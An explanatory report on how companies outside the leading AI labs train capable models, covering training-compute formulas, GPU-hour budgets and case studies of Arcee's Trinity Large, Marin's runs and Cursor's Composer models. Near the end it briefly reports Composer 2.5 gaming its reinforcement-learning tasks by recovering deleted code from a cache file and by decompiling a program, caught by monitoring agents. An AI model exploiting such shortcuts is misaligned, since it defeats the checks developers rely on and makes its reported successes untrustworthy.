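# How fast companies outside the leading AI labs can train capable models, and what access to compute has to do with it

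## What it takes to train a capable model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text and computer code and, with the right software around it, operates other programs. Its abilities come from training rather than direct programming. Thousands of specialised chips run for weeks, adjusting billions of numbers until the network predicts text well, and further training then turns it into an assistant. In late 2026 a handful of companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models with the best published results. Many others also train models, either by using rented chips or government-funded supercomputers, or by starting from a model that another company has released. How close they can get to the best models, and how quickly, depends a good deal on their access to computing power, or "compute". This matters to lawmakers too, because some AI laws impose duties only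 on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offers selected start-ups up to 1 million GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour), according to its announcement *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Cosine, a London company with computing time from the same programme, plans to have what it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model ready for deployment by the end of 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Whether such a plan is plausible depends on how much computation the model needs, how much the award supplies, how much work lies outside the main training run, and what the company means by "frontier".

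### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, short runs of characters that are often a word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions.

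In post-training, developers usually start by training the base model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and further updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some developers add a short "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. *SmolLM3*, an account of a small open model from Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting other people's models, describes a mid-training stage in which the model was trained on 100 billion extra tokens so that it could handle longer documents.

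A model's total parameter count is no longer a reliable guide to how much computation its training takes, because many developers now use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts splits much of the network into parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores run. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind from Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up. It has 400 billion parameters in total, of which 13 billion are active on any one token. The chips do no arithmetic for the experts that the router doesn't select, so the amount of arithmetic per token in training depends on the 13 billion active parameters. A dense model of 400 billion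 parameters would need about thirty times as much.

Despite this saving, the chips still have to hold all 400 billion parameters in memory, and a router can send too many tokens to the same few experts. The router was unstable in the first runs of Trinity Large, and the team changed its load-balancing method, among other things, before it got a stable run.

### Two ways to count training compute

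Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research organisation that keeps records on AI development, sets out two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model and its data:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

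The 6 has a simple origin, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* spells out. To process a token, the network does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. The other method starts from the machines:

**training compute = chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it delivers during training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers both formulas, but state the first for dense models, using total parameters. Applying it to Trinity Large's 400 billion total parameters would overestimate the model's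 training compute thirtyfold.

Now suppose that the thirty-person company plans a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters and has 10 trillion tokens of text. (The example is invented, with round numbers.) The first formula gives

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The company has 1,000 chips. Each can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak of Nvidia's H100, and the company's engineers reach 40% of that. Together the chips deliver 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the run takes 1.2 million seconds, or just under 14 days. The second formula then returns the same total:

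1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (1.2 × 10⁶) = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

In GPU-hours the run costs about 333,000, a third of a million-hour award.

The counts match here because the example fixes utilisation at 40%. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to assume a value, and the usual 30–50% would give estimates from 3.6 to 6.0 × 10²³. Peak speed is uncertain too, since chips work faster on less precise numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak for Nvidia's H800 that is about 50% higher for training with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A log of GPU-hours may also include time lost to crashes and time spent repeating calculations to save memory. The first formula leaves out the work of relating each token to all the others in the same document, which matters when documents are long and the model is small.

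Estimates of training compute are still useful, but these problems limit what we can conclude from them. The European Commission accepts a developer's own figure if it is accurate to within 30%. Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, labels an estimate "confident" when it expects the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value.

The first formula works poorly for reinforcement learning because it needs a count of training tokens, and this stage has no fixed body of text to count. The model generates its own text, most of which may never lead to an update. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. If the invented model generates 1 trillion tokens of attempts and the company trains it on a tenth of them, the total compute is about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP. The formula gives less than a quarter of that when applied to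 only the tokens used for training, and more than double when applied to all the generated tokens. Developers seldom publish either token count.

Counting GPU-hours works better than counting operations for reinforcement learning, because chips run far below their peak speed when they generate text. The utilisation figure is less certain, though. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, but for reinforcement learning they assume 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. At 10%, the hypothetical reinforcement learning stage would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, which is 17% of the main run's GPU-hours, even though it uses only 4% as many operations.

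What counts as training is partly a matter of convention. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out tests of the finished model. It may also leave out exploratory research that helps only through what the staff learn from it, which accounts for a large amount of compute.

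### The calendar of a model

A company first has to secure chips, either by renting them or by successfully applying for public computing time. It then gathers text, filters it, removes duplicates and, increasingly, uses other models to generate more. The order of these steps affects the resulting model. Arcee's team had to finalize the model's vocabulary of tokens before its multilingual text was complete, and Sirovatka and colleagues note that the vocabulary covers languages other than English less well as a result.

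Developers next do trial runs on small models of increasing size, to find mistakes in the design or data before a large run, where they would be ruinously expensive. Arcee trained two smaller models, with 1 billion and 3 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens each. It released both as products and also used them to test the data, design and training infrastructure for its large model. By the first formula, the two together took about 18% as much compute as the main run.

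The main run starts only then, and this is the stage that headlines report. Arcee's "33 days", reported in a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried, covers only pre-training. It leaves out the months the company spent preparing data and training the smaller models, and everything that came after pre-training. Any developer's "few weeks" may likewise cover only the main run. A main run can also fail and have to be restarted. The SmolLM3 team restarted theirs after 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the team's own account. Mid-training, post-training and testing for ability and safety follow the main run, and a bad test result can send the model back a stage.

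Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes published reports for showing only what worked, and is unusually open about what did not work for its own team. Experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the final run used. SmolLM3 was a small model from a team with a narrow aim. At companies that develop a whole line of models, final runs account for less than half of spending on compute for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu compared estimated spending on the final runs of released models with total R&D compute spending, using press reports for OpenAI and stock-market filings for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

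| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. These shares have wide error bars. MiniMax's depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12% without the company's video models. The shares also measure spending, and the final runs' share of actual operations is probably higher because experiments use chips less efficiently than a main run does.

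What does this do to the thirty-person company? Its main run needs 333,000 of its million GPU-hours. If it works as economically as the SmolLM3 team, experiments add at least another 167,000, and the whole project fits into half the award. If its final run makes up the same share of the total as at the three companies in the table, it needs somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5 million GPU-hours, and the award is too small. (Both figures are rough arithmetic from the ratios above.)

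The lower figure seems the better guide for a company that builds one model from a published recipe, since others have already run the failed experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect, expecting companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai does not, so the data are inconclusive. A company that plans to invent its own methods will probably need something closer to the higher figure.

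### Leading labs, outside firms and the gap between them

The hypothetical model is therefore feasible. Whether it would count as a "frontier" model depends on how that word is defined. In this report, a leading lab is a company whose newest general-purpose models set or nearly set the best published results. An outside firm is any other company that trains models. It may be an application company such as Cosine, which sells coding agents, a young model builder such as Arcee, or a consumer or industrial company that wants a model for its own products.

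A frontier-adjacent model is one that matches results the best models reached no more than about a year earlier. One year is a working cutoff with some support from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which concludes that abilities that appear at the frontier are likely to be widely available in less than a year. When an outside firm promises a "frontier model", frontier-adjacent is usually the highest standard it makes sense to test the model against. The test has to be for specific tasks, because a model can be a few months behind at coding and much further behind elsewhere.

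Some companies fit neither group well. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France train general-purpose models from scratch and do their own research, so they are labs, though not leading ones by this definition. They matter to outside firms mainly as suppliers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are also hard to classify. They have computing power on the scale of a leading lab, but Epoch AI cautions in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the companies with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

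That scale is hard to picture from the outside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies in the estimate, had about 615,000. If the thirty-person company's award is for chips of roughly H100 strength, OpenAI's machines could get through all million GPU-hours in about 35 minutes. (About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, so for R&D alone call it 70.)

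Established smaller labs are also far behind the leading labs. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Yet the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, although much of the remainder was used for other purposes, such as choosing what people see on social media. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Outside firms that rent chips do so in the same market, with far smaller budgets.

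## Training from scratch on rented chips

Until 2025, Arcee AI earned its money by post-training other companies' open models for corporate customers, usually on 64 H100 chips. It then decided to train a large model, Trinity Large, from scratch, which means starting from random parameters rather than from another company's finished ones. In an interview, Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, founder Mark McQuade and chief technology officer Lucas Atkins explained that Meta seemed to be losing interest in its open Llama models, that the best open models increasingly came from China, and that many of Arcee's American customers refused to use Chinese ones. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* adds a technical reason. On some demanding tasks, further post-training had nearly stopped helping because the underlying model lacked abilities those tasks required. Arcee has been unusually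 open about how the training went.

### What 33 days on 2,048 chips amounts to

Prime Intellect, a company that runs GPU clusters, provided 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which were then brand new. Pre-training took 33 days, so the run used

2,048 chips × 33 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.62 million GPU-hours.

That is over half as much again as the largest award in the British programme, and a B300 has more than twice the peak speed of an H100. With 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the first formula for training compute gives

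6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With that total, the second formula can be solved for utilisation. A B300 can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 2,048 of them would do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 33 days, ten times what the model needed. Utilisation was therefore about 10%. (This is a rough calculation from published figures, not a number from Arcee.)

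Utilisation of 10% is very low compared with the usual 30–50%, and even Denain and Wu's more cautious range for pre-training starts at 15%. Part of the gap exists because the first formula leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another. Judging by the layer sizes published by Sirovatka and colleagues, including it would add at most a fifth, raising utilisation to about 12%.

Lost time may explain more. Atkins said that the first ten days on the big model went badly, but it isn't clear whether the 33 days include them. If they do, the successful run took about 23 days and utilisation was nearer 15%. If they don't, the failed starts used as many as half a million GPU-hours on top of the 1.62 million.

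The chips caused delays too. Arcee chose B300s because nothing else would have let it train a model of this size by its deadline, but much of the standard software did not yet support them properly. Some versions of PyTorch, the library underneath the training code, did not fully support the B300, and later versions ran slower on that chip, so the team had to search the nightly releases for one that worked. Chips failed intermittently until new firmware arrived, and the data centre once took the cluster offline for a couple of days.

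The model's design probably contributes more to the low utilisation than the new hardware does. In a very sparse mixture of experts, the chips still have to move tokens and parameters around, but they do little arithmetic on each token. Arcee trained its two smaller models, which have the same kind of design, on 512 H200s, a mature chip. Atkins said those runs took a little over 30 days and about 45 days, which implies utilisation of roughly 5% and 9%. Both runs began on fewer chips, so the true figures are somewhat higher, but still low.

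An outsider who assumed the usual utilisation would therefore overestimate the compute of Trinity Large three- to fivefold.

Arcee AI says in its release post, *Trinity Large*, that the $20 million covered compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months. News reports tend to put this figure next to the 33 days, as if the main run alone had cost that much. Dividing $20 million by the GPU-hours of the main run gives $12 an hour, which would be a very high rent for one chip. At an assumed $5 an hour, the main run would have cost about $8 million.

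### Why the first runs failed

In the first attempts, the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) fell as expected, along curves much like those of the smaller models. After about a trillion tokens, Atkins said, the experts began to collapse. The router sent more and more tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the model stopped improving. A model in that state still needs memory for all 400 billion parameters but makes little use of many of them.

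Sirovatka and colleagues tracked the problem by comparing the load on the busiest expert with the average load. The imbalance would hold steady for a while and then climb suddenly. They first tried small fixes, such as a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the parameters smaller. Each helped for a time, but then the experts collapsed again. With little time left on the cluster, the team made six changes at once.

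The most original of these was to the way the training software balances the load. The software keeps a correction for each expert, called a bias, and adds it to the router's score when choosing experts. Lowering an overloaded expert's bias sends it fewer tokens. Arcee had been using a method from DeepSeek that moves every bias by the same fixed amount at each step. An expert with 1% too many tokens gets the same correction as one with four times its share, so the biases keep overshooting and never settle. Arcee's replacement makes the correction depend on the size of the imbalance:

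**correction = λ × tanh(κ × (average load − expert's load) ÷ average load)**

λ sets the largest correction, and κ sets how quickly corrections approach it. Tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so a huge imbalance can't produce a huge correction. Arcee set κ to 2. An expert that is 1% over the average then gets about 2% of the largest correction, and an expert with four times the average gets practically all of it. The software also blends each correction with earlier ones to smooth out noise.

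The other five changes were more conventional:

- The team went back from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers for the main calculations, which is slower but more precise.
- It doubled the number of ordinary dense layers at the start of the network from three to six.
- It added a small penalty for uneven loads within a single stretch of text, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi do.
- It stopped the model from relating tokens in one document to tokens in an unrelated document that happened to share the same stretch of training text.
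- It added a penalty to keep the model's output scores from growing too large. A bug set the weight of this penalty to zero, and the team had to bring it in partway through the run, at a hundredth of the planned strength.

After that the run was stable to the end, but nobody knows which of the changes fixed it. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* names the old balancing method as the root cause. Sirovatka and colleagues offer that only as a hypothesis, because they had no time to run the controlled tests that could confirm it. Another developer who copies only the new balancing method could therefore run into the same collapse.

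### From decision to finished model

Arcee made the decision in July 2025, just after releasing its first pre-trained model, a dense model with 4.5 billion parameters. Trinity Large would need about six times as much training compute as that model. The team took about two months to choose the architecture and then had to build it into the training software. It trained the smaller Trinity models next, followed by Trinity Large. Arcee released a lightly post-trained version, Trinity-Large-Preview, in January 2026, six months after the decision.

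The January version was unfinished. Arcee had used most of its cluster time for pre-training, and the model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Preview*, lists only 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning. Atkins expected to need another month of reinforcement learning. The finished reasoning model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, came out on 1 April, according to Vultr's *Trinity Large Thinking*, about two months after the preview. The whole project therefore took between eight and nine months, and the 33 days were about an eighth of that time.

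Thirteen people at Arcee worked on the model every day, but many people at other companies contributed too. DatologyAI, which prepares training data, supplied the text, and the technical report credits 30 of its staff. Prime Intellect ran the cluster, and several of its engineers are among the report's authors. A small company can evidently manage a run like this, but Arcee paid other companies to do two of the hardest parts.

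"From scratch" also needs some qualification, because Trinity Large learned from other models' output even though it inherited no parameters from another company's model. More than 8 trillion tokens of the data that DatologyAI prepared were synthetic, mostly web pages that other models had rewritten. Producing them took additional clusters, which had 2,048 H100s at their peak. For post-training, Arcee used some instructions that stronger models had written.

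All this was a large gamble for Arcee. McQuade said that the company committed 65–70% of its capital to the Trinity models and all but stopped looking for revenue in the meantime. (The Decoder puts the share at half, and the figures in Mint, $20 million out of $50 million raised, come to 40%.)

### How good the model is

The January preview performed roughly as well as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which was then about nine months old. It did slightly better on two of the four tests that Arcee published and clearly worse on the other two.

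By April the comparison was with much stronger models. The table shows scores for Trinity-Large-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models available that month. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and PinchBench tests agents. Arcee reported the Trinity scores itself.

| Test | Trinity-Large-Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 |
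|---|---|---|
| PinchBench | 91.9 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.3 | 89.2 |

Trinity came first on Tau2-Airline, another agent test, with a score of 88. But on GPQA Diamond, it got more than twice as many questions wrong as Opus 4.6.

The change in scores between January and April suggests why the gap differs so much between tests. In January, Atkins gave rough scores for an early version of the reasoning model: 75 on GPQA Diamond, 82 on MMLU-Pro and the mid-80s on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The April release scored 96.3 on AIME, up by more than ten points, but gained only about one point on each of the other two. Post-training may have greatly improved the model's mathematics, where a program can check the answers, while doing little for its broad scientific knowledge. A model gets that knowledge mainly from pre-training, on which Arcee can't come close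 to matching a leading lab's spending. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only a few scores, and the January ones are approximate.

It does fit Arcee's choice of target, though. Atkins said that a company that needs six months to train a model can't aim at whichever model is best on the day it starts. For pre-training, the team aimed at GLM 4.5, an open model that Z.ai released in July 2025. Sirovatka and colleagues report that their base model is competitive with it.

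### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

The closest comparison to Trinity Large comes from Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024 and now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit that wants academics to have models near the frontier. Marin publishes its code, data recipes and training logs as it works. Its largest model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and Marin trained it on 18 trillion tokens. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

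The cloud company CoreWeave delivered the chips several weeks early, which Hall (2026) recalls with some surprise in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. Larry Dial, who led the design of the model, says the schedule provided 768 of Nvidia's GB200s from 15 July 2026, with about 25 days to prepare, about 80 days to train and 15 days in reserve. The run started in August. Open Athena had announced that pre-training would end on 1 December, but it ended on 5 November, nearly four weeks early, according to Dial (2026) in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.

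The run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first formula, nearly twice as much as Trinity Large. It used about 1.5 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than Arcee's run, for a utilisation of about 19%. (These estimates assume 80 days and count each GB200 as one chip. If the name instead refers to Nvidia's two-chip module, the GPU-hours double and the utilisation halves.) Part of the difference is that Marin's model has more active parameters, so its chips do more arithmetic on each token. The team also planned around utilisation. Dial writes that every week they asked whether another week of tuning the software would give a better model by December than starting immediately.

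Marin prepared for surprises more systematically than Arcee could. In the month before launch, Dial's team used the new chips as heavily as possible and inspected plots by hand for anything odd. In about one trial run in ten, roughly once in 10,000 steps, an error in a calculation split across several chips made the size of the model's final layer collapse. The main run had about 390,000 steps, so this fault could have occurred dozens of times. The team also stayed close to the design of two earlier mixture-of-experts models, which had both trained without any sudden jumps in loss.

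Before the run, Marin published a forecast of its final result on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts text from many sources. It based the forecast on runs 300 times smaller. Both earlier models had finished within 1% of their forecast loss, and in early September Hall reported that the big run was following its predictions too. That is encouraging, but his report covers only the first few weeks, and the forecast is for the end of training. The forecast is also a fairly forgiving test. Open Athena called it a lower bound because the team planned to keep improving the model during the run, and the team did change the data mix. A final score better than the forecast would show that nothing had gone badly wrong, but it would be weaker evidence of how precisely Marin can predict a model of this size.

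A base model also needs further training to become a useful assistant, and Marin is further behind at this stage. On 29 October it released Snowball, a smaller model with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Much of his explanation concerns post-training. Open-source software for reinforcement learning is less mature than the leading labs' software, and there is little good public data for it. Other young companies buy private data sets and hire large engineering teams, which Marin chose not to do.

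The training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling fast. Snowball beats Marin's previous large model, a dense 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, on the tests that Marin published with the older model, using a tenth of the training compute. Some of the reduction comes from a sparser design. In a run with 129 billion parameters, Marin's switch from dense models to a mixture of experts made training 6.7 times as efficient in theory and 3.6 times as efficient in practice.

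### Other models from scratch

Press coverage of the other large open-weight models of 2026 has more detail on their size and scores than on their training. Two of them came from American start-ups that Nvidia has invested in. Poolside released Laguna S 2.1 in July, according to Mint. That month Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in early 2025, released its first model, Inkling. With 975 billion parameters, it was the largest American open-weight model at the time. The company rates it as competitive with the large Chinese open models, but its own charts show it behind Claude and GPT, according to a Register article reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

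The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan trained a larger model, LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6-trillion-parameter LLM*, reports that Meituan used Huawei chips, without any Nvidia hardware, and that the model outperformed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks. This suggests that a company without access to Nvidia's chips can still complete a very large training run, though the coding results don't show that LongCat-2.0 is as good as Gemini overall. The American start-up Zyphra had already trained a much smaller model, with 8.3 billion parameters, entirely on AMD chips, according to HotHardware's *AMD Zyphra GPU Cluster Gives Birth To ZAYA 1 MoE AI Model*.

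In the table, training compute comes from the first formula, and a dash stands for a missing figure.

| Model and developer | Parameters (active) | Chips | Pre-training | Cost | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large, Arcee AI | 400 billion (13 billion) | 2,048 B300s | 33 days | $20 million for four models, staff included | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Close to Claude Opus 4.6 on an agent test, 13 points behind on GPQA Diamond |
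| Marin 535B, Open Athena | 535 billion (23 billion) | 768 GB200s | about 80 days | donated compute | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Pre-training finished nearly four weeks early |
| Snowball, Open Athena | 67 billion (2 billion) | Google TPU v4s | – | – | 1.2 × 10²³ | 9–15 months behind open models of its size |
| Laguna S 2.1, Poolside | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion (–) | – | – | – | – | Behind Claude and GPT on the company's own charts |
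| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | 1.6 trillion (–) | Huawei chips | – | – | – | Ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding tests |

The table has too many gaps to give an average time or cost for a run from scratch. Companies advertise total parameter count most readily, but it is a poor substitute for the missing figures. Inkling has more than twice as many parameters as Trinity Large, but without Inkling's active parameter count and token count, it is impossible to tell whether it took twice the compute or ten times as much.

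### Failed runs and missing costs

The table includes only models that their developers finished. Companies rarely publish failed runs, so these cases can't show how often an outside firm spends its money and ends up with nothing. Arcee came close to that outcome, and it wrote in its release post, "We don't have infinite retries." If the six changes had not worked, it would have spent much of its capital on a model that stopped improving after a trillion tokens, and it would have had little reason to write a technical report about it.

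Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is a rare case of a troubled training run with a public record. Marin had one full-time employee when it launched the run, on borrowed chips that the owner could take back at any time. According to Marin's retrospective, the worst instability came between steps 70,000 and 80,000, when the loss kept jumping. Marin fixed this by changing the architecture in the middle of the run, and the model took about 10 billion tokens to recover. The last stage of training also went wrong, because a stored mathematics data set had contaminated the training data and the shuffling method was faulty, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin cleaned the data, replaced the shuffling method and ran the stage again. The model turned out well, but a company with a fixed lease might not have had time to repeat the stage.

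Published costs are hard to compare across companies. Many cover only the chips for the final run, without staff or experiments. Arcee's $20 million figure includes salaries and earlier models, so comparing it with a chips-only figure would make Arcee look wasteful. But it leaves out part of the cost of the model that scored close to Opus 4.6 on PinchBench, because Arcee gave the figure in January, before the two months of further post-training that produced that model.

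The figures that Arcee and its partners disclosed give a better idea of the total GPU-hours needed. The main run took 1.6 million. The two smaller models took up to 0.9 million, and the synthetic data took up to 1.5 million if DatologyAI kept its clusters at their peak for the full month. The main run could therefore have been as little as 40% of the total, not counting any failed starts or post-training. In the same proportions, a company with a million GPU-hours would have about 400,000 for its main run, slightly more than the 333,000 that the hypothetical thirty-person company needed.

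## Starting from another company's model

A company can avoid most of what Arcee went through by starting from a model that another developer has trained. Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a code editor with AI agents, released its first coding model, Composer 1, in October 2025. Less than seven months later it had Composer 2.5, which came third on an independent index of coding agents, behind agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Cursor built both Composer 2.5 and its predecessor, Composer 2, from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot.

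Cursor's main method was to train that model further. A developer can also enlarge an existing model before training it (upcycling) or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Many projects combine these methods.

### Training an open-weight model further

The developer downloads the model's parameters and continues training them. Continued pre-training works like ordinary pre-training but uses text chosen for a particular purpose, such as the mostly code data that Cursor used. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The first formula for training compute still applies, but only to the new tokens, so the developer doesn't need compute for the trillions of tokens that the model has already processed.

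Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). Suppose that the hypothetical thirty-person company trains it further with half of its million GPU-hours. It would have to spread a model of this size over hundreds of chips, so assume that they reach 20% of their peak speed instead of 40%. That gives

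500,000 × 3,600 × (0.2 × 10¹⁵) = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training on each token takes 6 × 32 billion operations, so the company could use half the award to train the model on about 1.9 trillion tokens, which is a lot of specialist text, and the other half for reinforcement learning. The resulting model would have four times as many active parameters as the one it planned to train from scratch.

The company would also start with far more general knowledge than it could afford to train into a model itself. Moonshot reports a score of 87.6 for Kimi K2.5 on GPQA Diamond, while Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 76.3 two months later. But the company would inherit the base model's weaknesses. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1. Further training on a few hundred billion tokens of code won't close that gap. The model's vocabulary and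 architecture are also hard to change afterwards, and training on a narrow subject can weaken abilities that the new text doesn't exercise.

Cursor regards some of that loss as a benefit. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, compared a model to a storage drive. He said its parameters can hold only so much, and Cursor wants to fill them with software engineering. He also credits this specialisation for Composer's low price. That can only be part of the reason, because Composer 2 has the same number of parameters as Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot's sparse design makes a model of that size cheap to run. Specialisation can still save money by helping the model finish in fewer steps, and Cursor penalised long attempts during training.

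### From Composer 1 to Composer 2.5

Cursor learned to train models in roughly the reverse of the usual order. Cassano said that mastering pre-training first would have taken a very long time to produce anything useful, so the company started with the last stage, reinforcement learning. Composer 1 came out on 29 October 2025 (Willison (2025), in *Composer*). Composer 1.5 followed in the next few months and, according to Cursor, used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Composer 2, released in March 2026, added continued pre-training.

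*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026) compares three candidates for Composer 2's base model on tests that Cursor designed for models it had not yet trained. The tests measured knowledge of programming libraries, the ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well the model predicted Cursor's own private code. Kimi K2.5 did best on the first test and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two, but Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents because reinforcement learning can change those scores drastically.

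Continued pre-training then had three phases. Cursor spent most of the compute on stretches of text up to 32,000 tokens long, extended the length to 256,000 tokens, and finished with a short round of example coding tasks. To check that continued pre-training was worth the money, the team ran a smaller experiment on three copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each copy got a different amount of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it.

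In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts the same coding problem several times inside a close copy of the Cursor editor, and the training software scores each attempt relative to the others. Researchers disagree about how much a model can gain from this. Some think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach, which would mean that the choice of base model limits how good the final model can be. A common way to test this is to count a problem as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. If they are right, training should raise the average score but not the score on this test. Chan and colleagues found that both rose. That is encouraging for firms that start from another company's model, though the base model might have found the same solutions if given thousands of attempts.

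This stage also suits companies that can't rent one huge cluster. The chips that update the parameters need fast connections, so they have to be in one place, but chips elsewhere can generate the attempts. Cassano said that Cursor used four clusters around the world, and that it borrowed chips from its live service when few customers were online. After each update, Cursor sent the distant clusters only the changes, which took a few gigabytes instead of the full terabyte.

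Composer 2.5 came out on 18 May 2026, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). It has the same base model as Composer 2, but Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In some of these tasks, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests show whether the model succeeded. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor used monitoring agents to catch this. A smaller company that missed it could spend its reinforcement learning budget training a model to exploit such shortcuts.

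### What the extra training achieved

The next table gives scores in per cent. SWE-bench Multilingual tests whether a model can fix bugs in open-source software, and Terminal-Bench tests it on command-line tasks. Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' real coding sessions. Where a model's developer reports a different score from the one in Cursor's comparison, the developer's figure is in brackets.

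| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
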